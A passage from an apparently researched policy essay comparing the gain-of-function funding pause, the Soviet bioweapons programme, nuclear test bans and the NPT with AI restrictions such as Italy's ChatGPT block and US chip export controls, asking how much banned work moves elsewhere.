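The reviewers examined four projects in seven years. Two were left over from the pause, and the reviewers approved them with changes. They rejected the dangerous part of a third project in 2019 and all of a fourth in 2024. Epstein notes that the low number surprised people who had helped design the policy. It also seems low given a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant research was escaping review.

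Funding agencies had to refer research for review only if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create a dangerous pathogen. In 2023, GAO found that this phrase allowed subjective and inconsistent readings, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. The review process also did not cover privately funded research.

The 2014 pause stayed in force for every other department because none of them set up its own review.

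### From suspension to prohibition, 2025–26

A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order halted federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House blamed researchers for using subjective readings of earlier policies to evade oversight.

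In June NIH gave its grant holders until the end of the month to search their projects for such work, according to the University of Maine. In July the American Society for Microbiology published a letter from 40 organisations protesting that officials had suspended dozens of grants, some for research plainly useful to public health (ASM, 2025). Opponents of the research were unhappy too, and Reason (2025) complained in September that the 120 days had passed without a policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

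The replacement appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for any experiment with a substantial risk of producing one of seven effects, if serious harm to society could follow. The effects include making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts. The 2017 review covered only human pandemics, but the new definition also covers crops, livestock and trade.

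Research that might fall into the prohibited class can receive funding only if an independent board finds that it doesn't. Applicants must submit a safety plan, but the plan is meant to ensure that the prohibited research never happens, and no level of containment makes that research permissible. The policy therefore bans funding for a class of research, whereas its predecessor set conditions on how scientists did it.

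The government left several ways for the research to continue. It acknowledged in a footnote that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though those that refuse could lose future grants. Purely computational research, including the design of new pathogens on a computer, remains allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution on an official list. A scientist could therefore switch to modelling, or a company could pay for the experiments itself. Frontier AI depends far less on federal grants and is mostly privately funded, so a funding ban would stop very little of it. A government that wanted to stop the work would have to prohibit it by law.

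Reactions were mixed even among people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch thought officials could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The virologist Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, partly because it rules out repeating the ferret experiments. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts worried the policy would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

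The policy was still being implemented in late 2026. The review board was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance to institutions by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies have finished their guidance and the review system is operating.

### Did the pause move work to Wuhan?

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, held an NIH grant called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence". It passed about $600,000 of the grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over five years. The institute collected bat viruses and built chimeras by giving one bat coronavirus, the "backbone", the spike proteins of others. Its scientists tested the chimeras in mice with a human version of the receptor to which the spike attaches.

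The claim that the pause pushed this work to China depends on the order of events.

| Date | The EcoHealth grant | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | The grant begins, with the Wuhan institute as a partner | No pause yet |
| October 2014 | Work continues | The funding pause begins |
| July 2016 | NIH decides that the planned chimeras fall outside the pause, and adds a condition | The pause is in force |
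| December 2017 | Work continues | The health department replaces the pause with its review |
| 2019 | NIH renews the grant with the same condition | The review is in force |
| April 2020 | NIH terminates the grant | The review is in force |

The NIH grant started four and a half months before the pause, not during it as Epstein writes, so the pause can't have caused the grant. The institute was already interested in these viruses by 2013, when its scientists reported a bat coronavirus able to infect human cells.

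Moving work to Wuhan would not have let an American grant holder avoid the pause, which applied to federal money wherever scientists spent it. Little comparable work had stopped in the United States. NIH let Ralph Baric's laboratory in North Carolina, the leading American group in the field, continue similar experiments it had begun before the pause. The eleven projects still stopped in 2017 were on influenza and MERS, while the Wuhan chimeras were made from relatives of the SARS virus.

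Chinese funders may still have seen an opportunity in the American pause and spent more on their own projects, though nobody has shown that they did. If they did, *g*, the growth in rivals' risk, would be positive in the formula.

#### The quarrel over the definition

A more serious charge is that the pause should have covered the Wuhan experiments and NIH let them through. NIH staff raised the question in 2016 but accepted that the chimeric viruses were outside the pause, partly because similar viruses in published experiments had turned out less harmful. As a condition of the grant, they required the Wuhan institute to stop and EcoHealth to tell NIH if any chimera grew more than ten times as well as its backbone virus.

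In one later experiment, mice infected with a chimera became sicker than mice infected with the backbone virus. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018.

Officials and critics often meant different things by "gain-of-function research." Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that funded the grant, shouted at each other about it in a 2021 hearing. Paul meant any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant research that met the test for special review. Epstein thinks the Wuhan work fits Paul's meaning, but that NIH was entitled to decide it did not meet the official test. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, made much the same distinction to a House committee in 2024.

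The official test still depended on what scientists expected to happen, which was a weakness because they were doing the experiment to find out. A rule for AI that applied only to models "reasonably anticipated" to have dangerous abilities would have the same weakness, since developers often discover what a model can do after training it.

The case also shows how little a funder may learn about work abroad. NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks in 2021 and never got them, and in 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. Its scientists had done some of their bat coronavirus work at a lower containment level than Baric's laboratory used. If American work had moved there, the danger ratio *k* might well have been above 1. But the evidence suggests that an American funder had already chosen a partner it could not inspect before any ban existed.

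#### The origin of COVID-19

None of this settles how the pandemic began. NIH maintains that the viruses studied under the grant were too different genetically to have become SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Even if NIH is right, that would not rule out an accident involving other work at the institute.

Official assessments of COVID-19's origin conflict. In 2023 four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory-related origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy with low confidence. The CIA joined them in January 2025, also with low confidence, and the White House has since presented a laboratory leak as the true origin. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards spillover from animals, but that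 it couldn't exclude a leak without data that China had not shared. GAO found no outbreak definitively traced to gain-of-function research, though one of its eight experts considered the link proven for COVID-19.

Proof of a laboratory leak would strengthen the argument for controlling such research, but it would not show that the 2014 pause had sent the research to Wuhan. A pause could still push research elsewhere even if the virus were shown to have a natural origin.

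### Looking for work that moved

Nobody appears to have published a count of the papers, staff or projects that left the United States because of the pause, and such a count would be hard to interpret. The pause did not restrict private or foreign funding, so a scientist could find a new funder without moving or breaking any rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers on gain- and loss-of-function research published between 2000 and mid-2022, roughly half of which had authors at American institutions. The work could have moved to many other places, and research there might have grown for reasons unrelated to the pause.

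Eleven projects are also very few. If all of them had moved abroad and each had produced two papers a year, they would have added 22 papers to a worldwide output of about 300 a year. If only one or two had moved, the change would have been too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

The pause had no proper comparison group either. The ten projects that NIH released come closest, and researchers could still check whether their staff stayed in the United States more often than the staff of the other eleven. But NIH didn't choose the ten at random. It presumably released the projects it thought safest or most urgent, and their scientists may have had less reason to leave.

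Researchers have studied an earlier set of rules more carefully. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened controls on who could hold dangerous pathogens. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for damage to American research on anthrax and Ebola and found that the number of papers rose. But productivity fell. According to *Pathogen Security*, anthrax research produced 17 papers per million dollars before 2002 and 3 afterwards, while the figure for Ebola fell from 14 to 6. For *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, it fell from 26 to 17.

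The regulations set conditions on research but did not ban it. Papers per dollar fell by 35% for *Klebsiella*, 57% for Ebola and 82% for anthrax. The *Klebsiella* figure suggests how much productivity would have fallen without the regulations. Regulation may have caused some of the extra fall for Ebola and anthrax, but the government was also spending heavily on biodefence, and new laboratories take time to publish. The growth in papers is weak evidence that scientists tolerated strict rules, because they may have stayed for the generous funding.

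The 2026 policy may provide better evidence. Universities that take federal life-science money will have to file annual reports of any privately funded experiments in the prohibited class, which should reveal some of the work that moves to private funders. Companies without federal grants won't have to report anything, so the least accountable part of the field will be missing from the figures.

### Recombinant DNA, and how moratoria end

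An older, widely admired moratorium began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing viruses through bacteria. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. NIH turned these rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the early fears faded.

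Berg later claimed that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium, but he could vouch only for open research, since outsiders knew almost nothing about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Conditions for the moratorium were also about as favourable as they could be, because few laboratories had the technique, the delay was short, and the people who stopped expected to write the rules for starting again.

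The rules that followed displaced some work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which the American guidelines allowed only in a laboratory with the highest level of containment. Harvard had no such laboratory, so the team flew to Britain to use one at Porton Down, a defence ministry site. The experiment was probably safer there than it would have been at Harvard, despite the move abroad to a military site, but it failed because of contamination. Meanwhile Genentech, a new private company, and its partners made the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines hardly restricted, and succeeded first. The guidelines had produced both displacement and substitution, and neither seems to have made the world more dangerous.

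Matthew Barnett, who opposed an indefinite AI pause in 2023, divides moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lift and those that become bans. He puts recombinant DNA and the 2014 funding pause in the first class, along with a partial American halt to consumer genetic screening in 2013. The second includes restrictions on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes, and the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium, which he treats as the forerunner of the 1963 treaty against tests above ground. The nuclear example fits imperfectly, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed, and the treaty moved their tests underground.

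Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI for more than ten years. One of his reasons is that a temporary pause might last until developers could prove their systems safe, which might take decades. He also doubts that a long pause could hold without something close to a world government, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. In his view, the longer a moratorium lasts, the more time the work has to move and the more reason excluded countries have to take it up.

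The American record since 2014 makes his first class look less secure. The funding pause seemed to end in 2017, but a new suspension in 2025 led to an outright funding ban. A pandemic and a different administration came in between, so the first pause was not the only cause of the ban. However, it left a vague definition and a review that satisfied neither side, and both helped the case for harsher restrictions.

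The 2014 and 2025 restrictions were to end on almost the same condition, that the government adopt a new policy. The first led to a review in 2017 and the second to a ban in 2026. An AI moratorium that lasted "until new rules are in place" could also lead to either, and a company deciding whether to keep its team in the country would have to guess which. Aguirre's proposal at least specifies what a developer would have to demonstrate before resuming work.

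## Arms bans followed by secret or relocated work

Nobody has shown that the American funding pause sent virus research abroad. But after three arms treaties of the 1960s and 1970s, some prohibited work clearly continued, either in secret or in places the treaties didn't cover. The effect on total risk differed greatly among the three.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons. Britain, which had already given up its own programme, proposed a worldwide ban. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then cut a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and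 it took effect in March 1975.

A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites across the whole programme, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of the sites were reserve factories that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists slightly more sites, with five run by the military and nearly 50 under civilian cover. The programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, according to FAS's *Biological Weapons*.

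In the spring of 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged exhaust filter, and nobody replaced it before the machines started again. Spores drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

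The United States suspected the real cause within a year but couldn't prove it. In October 1989, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg cites Politburo documents that prove he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Russia promised that year to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but the talks on access failed in 1996, and the three main laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

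#### Did the ban cause the secret work?

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, so the treaty didn't create it. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes the programme as stagnant by the late 1960s, when some commanders reportedly considered closing it. He dates the decision to rebuild it to between 1969 and 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

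Zilinskas finds many of the reasons for that decision inside the Soviet Union. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering and reportedly found that the leadership would pay for weapons much more readily than for medicines. An AI ban could have a similar effect, because researchers who lost their civilian funding would have a reason to tell a defence ministry that their work was vital to national security.

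The American halt may still have encouraged the Soviet expansion. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret as one reason for it, and secret weapons are more useful against a country that has stopped preparing for them. But Soviet officials seem not to have believed that the Americans had stopped. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that American weapons work was continuing. The FBI and the US Army had helped to spread this idea by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a covert American programme until mid-1971. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that this deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

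The displaced share *d* was close to zero because American and British weapons scientists didn't take their work to Moscow. Any effect of the ban belongs in *g*, the growth in a rival's risk, but most of that growth probably had other causes. Soviet scientists did benefit from earlier American work. According to Leitenberg, almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 was already visible in the American programme before 1969, and the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. A country that halts frontier AI work also couldn't take back what its rivals had already learned from it.

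The danger ratio *k* is harder to estimate, but it was probably above 1. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet Union classified the programme more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. At Sverdlovsk, officials had to deny making anthrax weapons, so they couldn't tell doctors that their patients had inhaled the spores.

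But some of that danger would have existed without a ban. The Soviet government also tried to hide the Chernobyl accident, though no treaty prohibited reactors. The weapons programme had also caused deaths long before 1972. In the 1930s a scientist who had unknowingly caught plague in the laboratory travelled to Moscow, where he and two people he had infected died. The records are too poor to compare accident rates before and after the ban. Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented accident in an illegal state programme since the convention took effect, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*.

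#### What inspections might have changed

The lack of inspections made cheating much safer. Zilinskas notes that most outsiders didn't understand how weak the convention was at checking for and punishing violations until the programme came to light. Inspections would have been difficult because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax, but inspectors on regular visits might have questioned why factories had far more capacity than civilian customers needed.

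The Soviet Union might have refused to sign a treaty that allowed those visits. If so, the realistic alternative to the convention was no treaty, and the Soviet programme would probably have continued anyway. The convention's failure to stop a determined cheat doesn't mean the world would have been safer without it.

### Nuclear tests move underground

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The following year, as alarm over fallout grew, the United Nations set up a scientific committee on radiation. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits the committee's first report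 with providing the scientific basis for a test ban.

The test ban took until 1963, largely because of a dispute over inspections. Monitoring stations could detect large underground explosions, but American research suggested that testers could muffle a 300-kiloton blast in a cavity so that it looked like a one-kiloton blast. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev regarded that as espionage, and in April 1963 he withdrew an offer to allow three visits a year.

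American, Soviet and British negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and they agreed on the text in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect without entering the tester's territory. All three countries continued testing underground.

The table adds up yearly figures from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

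| Country | Tests in 1954–63 | Tests in 1964–73 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 304 | 389 |
| Soviet Union | 213 | 174 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 537 | 566 |

The first decade includes almost three years in which all three countries had stopped testing, and a burst of tests in 1961–62 after the Soviet Union resumed. Countries worldwide carried out 600 tests through 1963 and 1,456 afterwards. France and China refused to sign the treaty and together held roughly 70 atmospheric tests after it. France moved its tests underground after 1974, and China held the last atmospheric test in 1980.

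People's exposure to fallout still fell sharply. The average yearly dose peaked at more than 100 microsieverts in 1963, around a twentieth of the dose from natural sources, and has since dropped to about 10 or less. *Changes in Tritium in Radioactive Fallout over Time*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, puts the average yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and 0.01 in 1999. Fallout decays and disperses, so doses decline once countries stop adding to it.

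A fully contained underground nuclear explosion releases negligible fallout, according to the United Nations, but one that breaks through to the surface can release a lot. In December 1970, an American test called Baneberry opened a crack in the Nevada desert and exposed 86 workers to radiation, though none received an excessive dose. Such leaks were infrequent, according to the UN radiation committee's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*.

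The three countries replaced almost all the tests they gave up, so *d* was about 1 when measured by number of tests. It was lower when measured by explosive power, because the biggest bombs were impractical to test underground. The committee found that 25 very large explosions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the power of all atmospheric tests. On either measure, *k* for fallout was close to zero, so the ban removed most of the harm that had alarmed the public even though testing continued.

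The treaty did much less about the arms race. An underground test could still show whether a new warhead worked, so for anyone who mainly feared better weapons, *k* was close to 1. America's military chiefs had supported the treaty on the condition that underground testing continued aggressively. Similarly, a rule that moved dangerous AI experiments into isolated laboratories might prevent accidents like the 2026 break-ins without slowing the development of the models themselves.

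The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, also bans underground tests. It still isn't in force because several states that must ratify it haven't. Yet the Arms Control Association lists only ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, by India, Pakistan and North Korea. Detection had improved by the 1990s, and the established nuclear powers had less reason to cheat because they could use computer simulations and the results of more than 2,000 earlier explosions.

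### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty fail?

Opponents of an AI pause often cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Its members, apart from the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, promise not to acquire one. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the treaty failed, citing four more countries that have since acquired the bomb. The article attributes most of the restraint elsewhere to American power, arguing that allies who expected the United States to defend them didn't need their own bombs.

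The count of four (Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea) is accurate for today's nuclear powers, but it makes the treaty look less effective than it was. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and Israel probably had a usable weapon by 1967, before the treaty existed. North Korea is the only country to have joined, left and built a bomb.

Many people in the early 1960s expected far more nuclear powers than the nine that exist in 2026. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be ten by 1970 and 15 to 20 by 1975. But he was describing a world without a test ban and trying to win support for one. His forecast can't show how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially since the 1963 test ban may have slowed the spread of weapons by making tests more expensive.

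Several countries also gave up nuclear weapons or stopped trying to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Libya abandoned their programmes before they had a weapon.

Some of these cases support the Free Beacon's explanation. Taiwan's secret programme ended after the deputy director of its nuclear research institute defected to the United States in January 1988 and Washington demanded its closure. Taiwan relied on American support against China, so it could hardly refuse. The article also notes that most South Koreans now want nuclear weapons, which it links to doubts about American protection. Sweden is harder to explain this way, because it was neutral and had no formal American guarantee. The article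 offers no evidence that guarantees mattered more than the treaty, and the two could work together. An ally may give up the bomb because it feels protected, and inspections can then reassure its neighbours that it has done so.

The treaty's own effect is hard to measure because countries with no interest in nuclear weapons had the least reason not to join. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb. A statistical correction can't remove every difference between members and non-members, but their finding is better evidence than a count of nuclear powers.

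Displacement, *d*, was probably small. Most countries that stopped did not pass their work to anyone else, and North Korea, for example, wasn't continuing a programme that Sweden had abandoned. But some knowledge spread illegally. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. For these covert projects, *k* may have been well above 1, since a North Korean bomb is probably more dangerous than a Swedish one would have been.

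Inspections also missed some violations. Iraq ran a secret uranium enrichment programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. They had been visiting the sites Iraq declared, but much of the illegal work took place elsewhere. Governments later agreed to give inspectors stronger powers.

### How AI differs from these weapons

These treaties required governments to give up less of commercial value than a ban on frontier AI would. No company depended on selling biological weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members keep civilian nuclear power under inspection, so in that respect it is more like a licence than a sweeping ban. A ban on frontier AI would take away a product that companies already sell to businesses and the public, so more people would have a reason to continue the work.

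Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and reactors need much less enrichment than most bombs. An AI model that is good at programming may also be good at hacking, and the same chips can train permitted or prohibited models. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because Biopreparat could hide behind a real pharmaceutical industry.

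A prohibited training run produces no signal as unmistakable as the shock wave from a nuclear test. A large data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing, so verifying a ban would require learning how the owner uses the chips.

Finished AI models are also much easier to copy than warheads. According to the Free Beacon, a treaty would come too late to stop AI hacking tools, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model to attack Taiwanese government websites. This is a strong objection to banning abilities that anyone can already download, but a weaker one to banning the development of more capable models, since those don't exist yet and can't be downloaded.

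## What restrictions on AI have displaced so far

By the end of 2026 several governments had restricted who could use particular models, who could buy the chips, or where companies could build data centres. Four of these serve as rough natural experiments. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and the United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. New York and Texas turned to data-centre pauses the same year.

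### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. It saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the model. The block began the next day and ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used the unexpected block in Italy to study programmers. It followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where people store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It recorded whether each user did any productive work there on each of four working days before the block and four after it. If activity changed only in Italy, the block was the likely cause.

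Overall output hardly changed. About 23% of users did some productive work on a typical day, and the block raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. People who had joined GitHub since 2017 became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, though this rise is not significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Project owners also accepted more of these newer users' changes, and that increase remains significant after the correction. Experienced users closed slightly fewer bug reports and other routine issues.

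An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), gave a much more dramatic result. It reported that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about half for two working days. The drop was only in software releases, which are rare, and only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. The other measures of output showed no significant change. Arguments about the harm done by the block should use the 2024 paper, which supersedes this version.

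Both versions found that Italians looked for ways to get around the block. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on Google's 100-point scale, than trends elsewhere in the European Union would have predicted. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Some people also used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Its use through unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 9% that week, but its use through ordinary entry points, which are easier to block, hardly rose.

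These figures don't measure what share of use was displaced. A search for a VPN doesn't prove that anyone used one to reach ChatGPT, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use. Many employers also forbid VPNs on work computers. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so some probably switched to it.

The Italians who evaded the block were also users, not developers. They could get around it in minutes with a browser and a VPN subscription because ChatGPT was still running on servers abroad. A ban on building frontier models would be much harder to evade that way. OpenAI's reaction is more relevant to developers. It added privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data, then returned to the Italian market. Because the conditions were easy to meet, its return is evidence about conditional rules rather than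 bans.

### Advanced chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022. It tightened the controls a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of one of them, the H20, before the United States began to require a licence for it in April 2025. The United States relaxed that requirement in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

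Chinese developers who wanted more computing power could buy domestic chips, rent foreign ones in another country, or buy smuggled ones. Of these options, only smuggling has detailed published estimates of displacement.

#### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, roughly as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

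Epoch reached this figure by blending two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from the legal supply chain in 2024 and 2025, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers that reporters had found in China by the amount each seemed to sell and allowed for buyers who import chips directly, which gave about 700,000.

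In the first estimate, a criminal case involving the server maker Super Micro and press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The Megaspeed figure is based on the other 50,000, which may have gone to China or somewhere else. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports no charges against the company or its chief executive. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips reached China, in which case the alleged total would be about 40% lower.

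The assumed detection rate matters even more, and it is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found four-fifths of the smuggling instead of a quarter, the estimated total would not be much larger than the known cases.

Other estimates are similar but not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone, compared with Epoch's 159,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the think tank's work and estimated a total of 452,000 through 2025. Epoch also used part of the think tank's method for its second estimate.

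Public records show only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures are almost certainly too low. Most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, so at least some smuggled chips went to buyers whose work outsiders can barely inspect. But these buyers might have had trouble getting chips legally under any export policy, so the 2022 controls didn't necessarily make the mix of users more dangerous.

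Smuggling also grew between 2024 and 2025. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers had moved to newer models. Tighter rules may have encouraged this growth. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025, while sales of the previously legal H20 were restricted. Epoch estimates that those chips had the computing power of about 44,000 H100s, less than half its estimate for an average quarter that year. The Financial Times figure therefore doesn't show by itself that smuggling surged during the restriction, though reporters presumably missed some of the trade.

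#### What the prosecutions add

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment alleges that the scheme began around October 2023. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, and EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant. Prosecutors believe the buyer sent most of the servers to China, but the indictment traces only about $510 million worth there.

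Prosecutors allege that the group filled a warehouse with dummy servers to fool inspectors after the real ones had left for China. They also describe a recording from December 2025, made the day before a Commerce Department inspection, in which Sun and his associates allegedly swap the servers' serial-number labels with the help of a hair dryer. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while pretending to work for the buyer's law firm.

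By November 2026 the government had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, Business Today reports. Prosecutors accuse one of them, the owner of a Californian computer company, of using false paperwork to send $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. He faces up to 20 years in prison (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The Sanders and Casar bill sets the same maximum sentence. The threat of long sentences has evidently not stopped chip smuggling when deals are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the chance of being caught seems low.

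Enforcement has stopped some shipments. Fortune (2026) describes a Florida case in which 400 older Nvidia chips got through, but officials disrupted two other attempts involving ten supercomputers and 50 newer chips. Epoch's database leaves out attempts known to have failed, but these still matter for judging the controls, because a restriction also works when it makes smuggling slower, riskier and more expensive. Resale prices in China can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

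#### Renting chips in other countries

Epoch's estimate covers only hardware that entered China. Chinese companies can also train models on chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until late 2026. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and trained a model on rented Nvidia servers. The Financial Times later reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, were training models in South-East Asia.

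Some of the chips may have travelled through the United States first. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies based there had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

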